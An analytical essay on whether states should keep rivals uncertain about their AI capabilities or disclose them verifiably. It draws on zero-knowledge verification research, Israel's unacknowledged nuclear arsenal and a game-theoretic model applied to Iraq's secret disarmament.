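# Strategic ambiguity versus verified transparency about national AI capabilities

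## What a state can hide about its AI, and what it can prove

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much of their capability to reveal to rivals. States have long made the same choice about weapons, hiding some, parading others and letting foreign inspectors examine a few. AI is harder for outsiders to observe than most weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a trained model is a very large file that its owner can use without releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the most capable systems could become "increasingly invisible both to the public and to policymakers".

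Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a rival uncertain about what one has or would do. Verified transparency means disclosing information that a distrustful rival can check for itself or through a method it trusts.

A national project might finish, but not release, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than anything on the market. This is plausible. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that the White House treated the arrival of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a chance to repair software before adversaries had similar tools. The government behind the national project can say nothing about its model, announce it, or let a rival check some claim about it.

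In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe the peacetime trade-off that secret military capabilities create. Revealing a capability can win political advantage, but hiding it keeps it effective in a war. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary might not be able to counter it. The model in the example fits the second condition poorly, since a rival that learns of it can start repairing its own networks the same day.

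### Five things a rival may not know

Uncertainty about a rival's AI is not one quantity. There are at least five separate things to be unsure of:

1. Whether the project exists. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a rival that can see the building may still not know that a national project runs inside it.
2. How capable its systems are. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* called China's progress toward the most advanced models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. A Chinese model that anyone could download, GLM-5.2, had just startled American observers by how well it worked as an agent. An unreleased model could presumably startle them more.
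3. How the project made them. This covers training methods, data, code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival needs these to copy the system. It does not get them by learning that the system exists.
4. What they are for. A model that finds software flaws can repair one's own networks or break into someone else's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argue that civilian and military uses of AI often work identically. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that as the claim of catastrophic military potential grows stronger, so does China's reason to see private American labs as part of a national-security project.
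5. What the state would do if provoked. If someone sabotaged the project's data centre, would the government protest, retaliate in kind or fire missiles? It may not have decided.

A government can disclose some facts about its AI and hide others. It might keep its methods secret but let everyone know roughly how good its systems are. The effects of openness probably also depend on what is disclosed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom judges openness about goals and safety measures plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but thinks that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives.

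### Hiding, hinting, announcing and proving

Writers on the subject use "ambiguity" and "transparency" for at least six policies.

| Policy | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hides the capability altogether | The United States concealed both the existence of the Manhattan Project and its methods for building an atomic bomb |
| Opacity | Refuses to acknowledge a capability that others largely believe it has | Israel and its nuclear weapons |
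| Calculated ambiguity | Stays vague about how it would respond to an act | American policy leaves open whether the United States would fight for Taiwan |
| Bluff | Claims or hints at a capability it lacks | In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of a Soviet missile force far larger than the real one |
| Unverified disclosure | Announces or displays a capability and offers no means of checking it | The United States unveiled its F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War |
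| Verified transparency | Lets a distrustful rival check a claim | American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a radiation detector to tell banned missiles from permitted ones |

Unverified disclosure differs little from bluffing. The website War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the two stealth aircraft as a success of peacetime competition, in which a state can reveal a weapon partly to make its rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also discusses disclosures meant to make competitors spend money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. Such an announcement can be entirely true and still be meant to mislead. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes China and Russia selectively disclosing advanced weapons to make rivals revise their military assessments.

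A rival cannot easily tell an honest announcement from a bluff. Short of allowing inspection, a government can send what a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that hurts the sender if it fails to follow through. It might publicly commit to testing its models, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or spend heavily on testing facilities that make sense only if it means to use them. Such signals work better for promises than for facts, because a sincere promise to test a model doesn't show how capable the model is. The US–China dialogue on AI that began in 2026 also has no verification mechanism, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

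### How a proof can confirm one statement and hide the rest

Cryptographers found in the 1980s that a rival can check a claim without seeing the information behind it. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who devised the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain a zero-knowledge proof with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. She pours the same large number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, picking a new random number for each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If all nine pairs match, he has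 good reason to believe that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob learns almost nothing about that number, because each total also includes a large random number of marbles that he never saw counted.

If Alice's bags differ, she can cheat only by rigging one pair of buckets to cancel the difference and hoping that Bob leaves that pair uncounted. Her chance of success is one in ten for one round and one in a thousand for three, and Bob can ask for as many rounds as he likes.

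Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a zero-knowledge test for solid objects. It lets an inspector check whether an item matches a reference warhead without learning the warhead's design. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner loads sets of neutron detectors with the equivalent of a photographic negative of the reference warhead. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes with which item, and the owner then fires neutrons through each item onto its detectors. If the item matches, the image and the negative add up to a uniform reading, the same one the detectors would give with nothing in the beam. The team tested the system on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. A matching pattern passed without revealing its layout, and the system detected patterns that differed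 significantly. The design stays hidden only if the owner is honest, because a fake leaves visible features in the final image.

The other route is a trusted inspection device, which measures everything but displays only a green or a red light. The radiation detector in the table follows this approach. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and the detector told them apart by their neutron emissions. With more ambitious devices, the owner has to be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner has not tampered with it. Philippe and colleagues report that nobody had found an easy way to satisfy both. Ten years later, the method still has no treaty record for warheads,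 because no state has yet tried to confirm another's dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, 2026).

The same mathematics applies directly to AI. The project publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that model without exposing the weights. It can then prove, for example, that this model reaches a stated score on questions the inspector picked. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that do this and finds that the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one for a single step of fine-tuning (adjusting a model after its main training) takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio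 held for the largest models, proving every step of a training run would take something like a thousand times as long as the run. Trusted hardware is much faster, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, which is awkward to ask of China when the manufacturer is American.

A harder limit is that a proof about one model cannot establish that the project has no better model in another building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate checking what a state declares from checking that it has left nothing undeclared. Verifying a claim such as "no training run exceeded this size" requires both accounting for the known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually do this with chip features, monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage, but they expect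 cheats to get round the technical parts until research advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it does not scale well or provide continuous monitoring.

Even if engineers solve all of this, a zero-knowledge proof still reveals the claim it proves. It reveals nothing else, but the claim may be what the rival most wanted to know. Warhead researchers have met a milder form of this problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that the properties an inspector checks for "may constitute sensitive information themselves". But the inspector already knows that the owner has nuclear weapons, so confirming that a warhead is real usually gives away little, and the secret worth protecting is the design. With the unreleased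 model, what it can do may be a more important secret than how it works. A proof that the model breaks into 90 per cent of a set of test networks could hide every line of code and still show the rival how far behind it is.

### What rivals do with doubt

Whether that revelation is dangerous or calming depends on how states react to it. The main worry is racing, in which a state invests faster, putting more money, chips and people into getting ahead, and may also lower its safety standards, for instance by testing a model for days instead of months. Faster investment and lower safety standards often go together, but a policy can improve one and worsen the other. For example, a state that learns it is far ahead might restore its safety testing while the state that learns it is far behind doubles its budget. Experts also disagree about which matters. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues,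 Miles Brundage treats speed as a danger because it leads developers to cut corners, whereas Sarah Kreps argues that a fast race could be safer than a slow one, provided the competitors can see each other's progress.

The case for leaving rivals unsure runs roughly as follows:

1. A state attacks a rival, or stakes everything on beating it, only when it is fairly confident of the outcome.
2. It cannot be that confident while the rival's capability and likely response remain in doubt.
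3. Verified facts can supply the missing confidence, by showing a leader that it can win or a follower that it is about to lose for good.
4. So doubt restrains both racing and attack, and a state should preserve it.

Eric Drexler defends much of this in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He argues that no state today can justifiably expect to win, and that the prospect of one side becoming sure it will win could itself provoke a catastrophe.

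The opposing case starts from a different guess about how governments handle ignorance:

1. A state that cannot see into a rival's AI programme plans for the most threatening capability that the evidence does not rule out.
2. That makes it spend more, skimp on safety and think about striking early.
3. The truth is usually less alarming than the worst case.
4. A rival's word cannot rule out the worst case, since a dangerous rival would offer the same assurances. A fact that the state has checked can.
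5. So verified facts reduce both racing and attack.

Kreps takes this side, holding that uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation. The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because proof that a rival really was about to pull decisively ahead would not calm anyone.

The two camps are closer in practice than their premises suggest. Drexler also wants verification, but would still allow states some limited concealment. Kreps assumes that outsiders can see test results and the scale of training while designs and data stay private. Neither asks a government to hand over its methods, so they mostly disagree about whether a rival should know how capable a state's AI systems are.

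## Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons as a model of restraint

People who think uncertainty about a state's capabilities restrains its rivals can cite Israel, which has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s but has never admitted it. No other state in the Middle East has built any. If Israel's silence is the reason, a government with a powerful unreleased AI system might do well to stay silent too. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli programme, and William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive in Washington, have collected and published American documents that provide much of what historians know about how Israel's policy began.

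### From the Dimona reactor to a private understanding

In 1958 Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion wanted a nuclear deterrent because the Arab states spoke of destroying Israel and together had much larger armies. American officials did not work out what the site was until December 1960. Ben-Gurion then said publicly that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

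In 1963 President Kennedy demanded that American scientists inspect Dimona twice a year. In letters published by the National Security Archive (2019), he warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get "reliable information" about the site. That April he asked Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister who ran the nuclear project, about it. Peres promised that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region and would certainly not be the first to do so. He said years later that he had improvised the answer to avoid either revealing a secret or telling an outright lie. It became Israel's official formula. By 1966 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had observed that the pledge might still allow something "akin to eight months of pregnancy", according to a record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

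Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, let the American scientists into Dimona, but Israel controlled what they saw, which made their visits nearly worthless as verification. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) describes the visit of January 1965. Washington had asked for at least two days on site, full access to the reactor and its operating records, and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying that the scientists were guests and not inspectors. Three experts got about ten hours, and their hosts ended the tour before they had seen inside every building. They reported that there was "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme at Dimona. Nine American teams went there between 1961 and 1969, and none of them learned of the six-storey underground plant for extracting plutonium. By the war of June 1967, Israel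 had secretly assembled two nuclear devices.

In November 1968, when Israel wanted to buy F-4 Phantom aircraft, the American and Israeli governments finally had to discuss what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, held that a country introduced nuclear weapons by having them. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, argued that it would also have to test them and declare them publicly. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reports that, on hearing this, Warnke realised Israel already had the bomb.

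Richard Nixon took office two months later, and his officials spent much of 1969 arguing about what to do. Most of the senior ones wanted to put pressure on Israel. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that a failure to do so "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", in a memorandum that Burr and Cohen (2014) published. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was less sure. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) reasoned that the United States wanted Israel not to have the weapons but probably could not control that. It might at least persuade Israel to keep them secret, which would be enough, because an Israeli programme's international effects were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He also raised the objection that Washington would be ignoring an Israeli bomb while telling everyone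 else not to build one.

Nixon decided against using the Phantoms as leverage. On 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone, and no record of the conversation has surfaced. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged, openly or tacitly, that Israel had the capability. Kissinger later noted that Nixon had asked her for "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and no test programme. The following February Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The visits to Dimona stopped. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), American intelligence was convinced by 1975 that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department refused to tell Congress.

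### What silence is supposed to have achieved

The case for opacity as a form of restraint goes roughly like this:

1. Arab governments could not have ignored a declared Israeli bomb without looking weak. While Israel said nothing, they were under less public pressure to match it.
2. A declared bomb would have forced Washington either to punish Israel or to give up its campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. Silence spared it the choice.
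3. Arab leaders believed that the bomb existed anyway, so it still deterred them.
4. So Israel got the protection of nuclear weapons without starting a regional arms race.

INSS's *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, by the historian Adam Raz, recounts how Israeli supporters of the policy argued from the beginning that playing down the programme in public would weaken the neighbours' motives for building their own nuclear weapons.

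#### Washington

The American documents support the claim about Washington well. Kissinger wanted the programme kept quiet for more or less the reason the argument gives. The memorandum that Ynet reproduces shows he feared that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb "might spark a Soviet nuclear guarantee for the Arabs". The Soviet Union never gave one, but since Israel never declared its weapons, nobody can tell whether a declaration would have prompted it to.

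But the same documents show that doubt caused the earlier crisis. Kennedy came close to an ultimatum in 1963 because he could not find out what Israel was doing. The pressure ended in 1969, when American officials were fairly sure what Israel had and Meir had apparently promised to keep it hidden. American uncertainty is therefore an unlikely explanation for the settlement.

#### Egypt

Egypt is the most important test of whether silence spared Arab governments the need to respond, because it led the Arab side and had its own nuclear programme. The programme was most active from 1960 to 1967. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* notes that analysts trace much of the programme's support in those years to Ben-Gurion's announcement of the reactor at Dimona. His assurance that the reactor was peaceful did not satisfy Egypt. The National Interest's *Egypt Can't Make Up Its Mind about Iran's Nuclear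 Program* reports that President Nasser said Egypt would get nuclear weapons "at any cost" if Israel acquired them.

Egypt then signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981. This looks like a success for Israeli silence, but the dates are awkward. Egypt signed a year before Nixon met Meir. An American memorandum from around the spring of 1969, quoted by Israel National News, records that every Arab country except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed by then. The understanding of 1969 can't explain those signatures. The earlier pledge not to be first might have made signing easier to defend at home, but there are plenty of other explanations:

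- The National Interest's account has the defeat of 1967 halting Egypt's nuclear ambitions.
- Cairo considered the estimated $400 million cost of a weapons programme prohibitive and seemed to rely on protection from the great powers, according to a report from the period, JTA's *Egypt Has Shown No Inclination to Enter Nuclear Race Says Monitor Correspondent*.
- The Soviet Union and China, which Egypt had hoped would supply sensitive technology, held back.
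- By 1981 Egypt wanted foreign nuclear power stations, and FAS explains the ratification by the need to conclude agreements for building them.

Egypt had also made peace with Israel in 1979. INSS's *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma* describes Egypt as careful from then on not to press the nuclear issue hard enough to endanger its relations with Israel or the United States. Because Egypt had so many other reasons not to build a bomb, it's hard to say how much Israel's opacity added. Most plausibly, it made that choice easier for Egyptian leaders to defend in public. Even that effect had limits, since Egypt suggested before the NPT's 1995 review conference that it would not support extending the treaty indefinitely unless Israel joined, as The Washington Institute reported.

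#### Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran

Other governments in the region did try to get nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center lists covert efforts by Iraq, Iran and Syria. Libya also made an attempt. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Force therefore accounts for a good deal of the nonproliferation that proponents of the model attribute to Israel's silence about its own weapons.

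Bombing rivals' nuclear programmes may also have helped Israel stay silent about its own weapons. A neighbour with an openly declared bomb would have put Israel under heavy pressure to declare its own, and Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly said in 2001 that a nuclear-armed Iran would oblige Israel to end the policy. If the policy depends on such attacks, the case for treating it as a model of restraint is weaker.

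None of this proves that opacity made the other programmes worse. Iraq and Iran fought an eight-year war against each other, so each had reasons to want a bomb whatever Israel said about its own. One episode, the 2007 strike on Syria, also fits the argument. Arab governments said so little afterwards that the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* wrote of a "synchronized silence". They evidently preferred to stay out of a nuclear quarrel when nothing forced them into it.

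#### Deterrence

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 even though their leaders had strong reason to think it had nuclear weapons. Defenders of opacity reply that the attackers limited their aims. The Israeli strategist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1989 that Israel's nuclear weapons had forced this restraint and were still keeping Arab states from trying to destroy the country.

That could be right, but Egypt and Syria were fighting over land they had lost in 1967, and their armies might not have been able to go much further anyway. Yair Evron, another Israeli scholar, concluded that Israel's conventional forces, not its nuclear weapons, had deterred its enemies. Later attacks don't settle the question either. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and Iran fought a 12-day missile war with it in 2025. Neither threatened to destroy the country, so both are consistent with the view that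 nuclear weapons deter only attacks that would.

### Rivals knew, but Israel did not say

For most of the policy's history, Israel's rivals had little doubt that it had the bomb, although the policy's usual name, "nuclear ambiguity", suggests otherwise. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, gave the site's secrets to the *Sunday Times*, and French sources confirmed them. Shimon Peres, then prime minister, told a group of editors in 1995 that if he got peace, "we'll give up the atom". Ehud Olmert made a similar slip as prime minister in 2006, and JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* counts both remarks as breaches of the policy.

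Israel has not acknowledged its nuclear weapons, and this can matter even when their existence is no secret. Suppose that the president of Egypt privately believes that Israel has the bomb, as do his generals and most newspaper readers. He can still do nothing, because nobody has officially raised the question with him. If Israel announces its weapons, everyone knows that he knows, and doing nothing becomes a visible choice. If opacity works, it works by keeping him from having to make that choice publicly, which doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about the weapons.

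Vanunu's disclosure is the closest thing to an experiment. If doubt about the bomb's existence had been restraining the region, a newspaper's account of the plutonium plant should have changed something. But Egypt stayed in the NPT, the United States did not punish Israel, and Israel continued to say nothing. Some doubt remained, for instance about how many weapons Israel had and when it would use them, but the case is still weak evidence that not knowing a rival's capability makes states cautious.

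The period of real uncertainty, from the discovery of Dimona until about 1968, was the most dangerous. Egypt's nuclear programme was at its most active, Nasser spoke of attacking Dimona pre-emptively, and Israel came close to a break with its main supporter.

Israeli leaders deliberately encouraged the doubt. Ben-Gurion told the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, that it helped Israel if Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured". Eshkol asked Washington not to tell Nasser about the coming visits to Dimona, so that he would not be "completely assured". Barbour warned Eshkol that Nasser might conclude that Israel was getting the bomb and Egypt had to strike first. Kennedy agreed to the request but disagreed with the reasoning. *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* records a message in which he saw "real advantages for security in setting to rest any fears" that might push others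 toward nuclear weapons. His ambassador in Cairo thought earlier American assurances to the Arabs had already helped calm things.

This episode only partly supports the case for transparency, because the assurances were wrong. American officials told Arab governments that the reactor was not producing weapons, but they based this on visits that had missed the underground plant, and Egypt had no way to check.

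Doubt affected Israel as well. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019), Israeli leaders feared an Egyptian air attack on the Dimona reactor in May 1967 and rushed to prepare a usable nuclear device. An American defence study, *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), concludes that they wrongly expected a joint Soviet and Arab attack on the reactor, which the Soviet Union had no intention of making. Elbahtimy's *Missing the mark* (2018) finds that Dimona played only a marginal role in Egypt's path to the war. So Israel seems to have assembled its first bombs partly in response to an attack plan that did not exist.

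A single decade is limited evidence. Egypt was more ambitious before its defeat in 1967 than after it, and it might have been just as active if it had known everything about Dimona. But this was the only period when Israel's rivals were truly unsure of its nuclear capabilities, and they showed little sign of restraint.

### The Israeli argument over ending it

Israelis have argued about the policy since it began. Moshe Dayan, defence minister during the 1973 war, came to favour an open deterrent, partly because matching the Arab armies tank for tank cost too much. Government reviews in 2002 and 2006 endorsed silence. Other critics care more about the policy's effect on Israel itself. Cohen and Burr wrote in 2006 that total secrecy was inconsistent with liberal democracy and exposed the United States to charges of a double standard, and they called for a new arrangement in which Israel would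 tell the truth. Raz proposes a milder change, arguing that officials have stretched a policy about facts into a ban on almost any discussion and that it should return to its original limits.

The war with Iran in early 2026 revived the case for Israel to say more about its nuclear weapons. In *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure' Could Prevent a Catastrophic War*, Louis René Beres, an American professor who has long written on Israeli strategy, argues that these weapons can deter an enemy only if it believes that they would survive a first strike, that they could get through its defences, and that Israel would use them. He thinks silence weakens the third belief most, because an enemy that imagines only city-destroying bombs may doubt that Israel would use one to answer, say, a chemical attack. He therefore argues that Israel should let it be known that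 it also has more limited options. The JURIST commentary makes the same case at more length and adds that Israel could let details about targeting, basing and the ability to penetrate defences "leak out" without announcing anything.

Defenders of silence have several answers to proposals of this kind:

- Disclosure would hand neighbours the public reason to respond that opacity denies them. Beres himself expects Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia to have stronger motives for nuclear moves after the war, so this objection bites.
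- It would break the bargain with Washington, which promised to leave the programme alone only while it stayed out of sight.
- Israel can rely on American support and on the widespread assumption that it has the bomb, as the former prime minister Ehud Barak has urged it to do.

INSS, an Israeli security institute, warned in a March 2026 paper that an Iranian regime that survived the war might see nuclear weapons as its only reliable protection. It urged Israel to insist on the complete dismantling of Iran's uranium enrichment. If Israel achieved that, it would have much less need to disclose its own nuclear weapons.

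Beres is probably right that a deterrent works better when the enemy knows it would survive an attack, but it's less clear that Israel's enemies now doubt that its deterrent would. Since the 1990s Israel has been buying submarines that outsiders think can carry nuclear missiles, and it has declined to say what is on board. Beres and the defenders of silence both think Iran knows Israel has the bomb, but they disagree about the details.

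### Why the policy would be hard to copy with AI

Israel's nuclear opacity lasted partly because of circumstances that had little to do with the government's silence. A government that tried the same policy with an advanced AI system would lack most of them.

Israel was the only state in the region with the bomb, so its neighbours could stay out of a race, and the NPT gave them a respectable way to do it. The United States and China are both already building advanced AI, and neither has a comparable treaty to join. If one of them declined to acknowledge a new system, that would not spare the other a decision about whether to compete, because the other made that decision long ago.

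Israel had a powerful patron in the United States, which sold it aircraft, stopped asking to see Dimona and gave it political cover at NPT conferences. Neither the United States nor China has such a patron. The analogy might suit a smaller country better. An American ally with a secret AI project could plausibly reach a quiet understanding with Washington, though we would learn little from that about how Beijing would react.

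Israel's arsenal changed slowly, and this difference from AI is probably the most damaging to the comparison. A bomb from 1970 could still destroy a city in 1990, so a rival that had roughly estimated Israel's arsenal could keep relying on that estimate. Estimates of AI systems go out of date in months, and GLM-5.2 surprised American observers even though it was public. A government that refused to acknowledge its best AI systems would therefore leave its rivals more ignorant each year. It might try to copy Israel's position after 1969 and end up with something closer to that of the mid-1960s.

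A nuclear test is a single, unmistakable act, and Israel could keep its promise by not carrying one out. Even the one suspected test was deniable. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic. Some researchers attribute it to an Israeli test, but a White House panel judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. AI has no equivalent act that a country could avoid. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon does, but people have to test an AI model to find out what it can do, and many of the people who test models want to publish their results. A bomb can also deter while it is in storage, but an AI system is mostly valuable when people use it, and using it tends to show others what it can do.

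Israel's programme belonged to the state, and a military censor could keep it out of the newspapers. The leading AI developers are companies that need customers and investors, so they announce new models and publish their test scores. A government could keep a national AI project secret, but foreign analysts could still look at what the companies were selling and assume that the project was at least as good.

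## How doubt can protect a weaker state, and how it failed Iraq

Most of Israel's neighbours believed that it had the bomb, so its history can't show much about what happens when a rival doesn't know whether a weapon exists. Iraq is a better test. By the late 1990s it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, yet governments across Europe and the Middle East suspected that it did. Whether such doubt protects a weak state depends on what its enemies fear.

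### When doubt can replace a weapon

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a confrontation between a big power, which everyone knows has advanced weapons, and a small power, which starts without them. The game runs in this order:

1. The big power privately learns how much it would gain from attacking. The small power privately learns whether its own government is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy government is still rational, but it might share weapons with terrorists, so the big power has more to fear from leaving it armed.
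2. The big power can send a message, which costs nothing and commits it to nothing.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only the small power sees the result.
4. The small power decides whether to admit inspectors. They never make mistakes about weapons, but they can't tell a crazy government from a normal one.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

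Some big powers are doves, which gain nothing by attacking an unarmed country. Others are hawks, which attack even if inspectors find weapons. Opportunists fall in between, attacking a small power they know to be unarmed but leaving an armed one alone.

If the truth about the small power's weapons always comes out, an unarmed small power can expect an attack from any opportunist, so it tries to arm. If inspectors never come, the more cautious opportunists hold back because they might run into hidden weapons, and the small power gets some protection without building anything. It can't stay unarmed every time, though, because the big power would work this out and the doubt would vanish. In the resulting equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, a normal government arms only some of the time. It doesn't have to choose at random. If only the small power knows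 what its programme would cost, it can arm when the cost is low and refrain when it is high, and outsiders will still be unsure.

In this equilibrium, an armed small power refuses inspections that would prove its strength, because the big power would take the revelation as a sign of a crazy government. Without that suspicion, armed states would reveal their weapons, and the big power could infer that any state that revealed nothing was unarmed.

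Baliga and Sjöström give exact conditions for doubt to reduce arming. They depend mainly on κ, the cost of a weapons programme divided by both its chance of success, s, and the value of the weapons to the small power if someone attacks it, g. The other quantities are:

- c, the damage that hidden weapons would do to an attacker
- h and z, the harm to the big power from leaving an armed government alone, if that government is normal (h) or crazy (z), and m, the average of the two weighted by how likely each is
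- L, what an attack costs an unarmed small power
- F(x), the probability that the big power's gain from attacking is below x

An invented example can show roughly where the thresholds fall. In it, the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to lie anywhere from −50 to 100, c is 100, h is 40 and z is 120. One government in ten is crazy, a programme succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and L is twice g.

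- Doubt reduces arming if κ > 1 − F(s(c − m)). The right-hand side is the chance that the big power would attack even if it expected every small power to try to arm. In the example it is 0.39.
- Every type of big power prefers doubt to disclosure if κ > 1 − F(t), where t = sh(c − m) / ((1 − s)c + sh). In the example this threshold is 0.45.
- Both results also require κ < (L/g)(1 − F(0)) − (L/g − 1)(1 − F(c − z)), which comes to 0.53. Above that, a normal government stays unarmed even if it can't hide anything, so the big power gains nothing from doubt.

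If κ is 0.50 in this example, a normal government starts a weapons programme about 62 per cent of the time under complete doubt and every time under full disclosure. Forcing inspections on it would therefore make it more likely to arm. This result holds only when the cost of arming is high enough to make a government hesitate but low enough to tempt it, so the model doesn't show that doubt is generally better.

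Doubt can hurt the small power even when it benefits the big power. Some opportunistic big powers attack an armed country by mistake, when they would have left it alone had they seen its weapons. The big power's messages don't reliably prevent this. An opportunist that wants information can trigger inspections by sounding tough, but this also encourages the small power to arm. Hawks have a reason to sound as conciliatory as doves, and if there are too many hawks, the small power stops believing any big power's messages.

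### The same doubt can invite an attack

Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs also show when doubt backfires. Let a be what an attacker gains by striking an unarmed country, p the chance that the country has hidden weapons, c the damage those weapons would do in a war, and d the harm from leaving an armed country alone. The expected gain from striking instead of waiting is a − p(c − d). A higher chance of hidden weapons therefore makes striking less attractive if c is larger than d, and more attractive if d is larger.

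The table gives invented numbers for two attackers. One mainly fears retaliation (a = 30, c = 100, d = 20), and the other mainly fears what the country will become if left to grow (a = −20, c = 30, d = 100).

| Chance of hidden weapons | Expected gain from striking, if the attacker fears retaliation | Expected gain from striking, if the attacker fears future growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +22 | −13 |
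| 40% | −2 | +8 |
| 80% | −34 | +36 |

At 40 per cent, the same doubt that deters an attacker afraid of retaliation provokes one afraid of its rival's growing power. The second attacker would lose by attacking a harmless country, but it strikes because it thinks waiting would be worse. This is a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Baliga and Sjöström briefly discuss a "tough dove" with preferences like these but focus mainly on opportunists.

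Their model also leaves out the time it takes to build a weapon. An unfinished programme can alarm an enemy before the country has a weapon to retaliate with. They acknowledge that a country at this stage may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack, but they leave that problem, the one that mattered most for Iraq in 2003, to later work.

### Iraq's secret disarmament

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations resolution required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under international supervision before it could freely sell oil again. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, directed the Iraqi response. In an Oxford lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounts that weapons scientists advised Kamel to declare everything, because nobody could hide such large programmes from inspectors with unlimited access. Kamel decided to admit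 only what he thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy carrying nuclear equipment away from a site they had come to inspect.

Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors didn't know about. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq did not properly document what it had destroyed. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, later compared the damage Saddam's decision did to Iraq with the damage done by the invasion of Kuwait.

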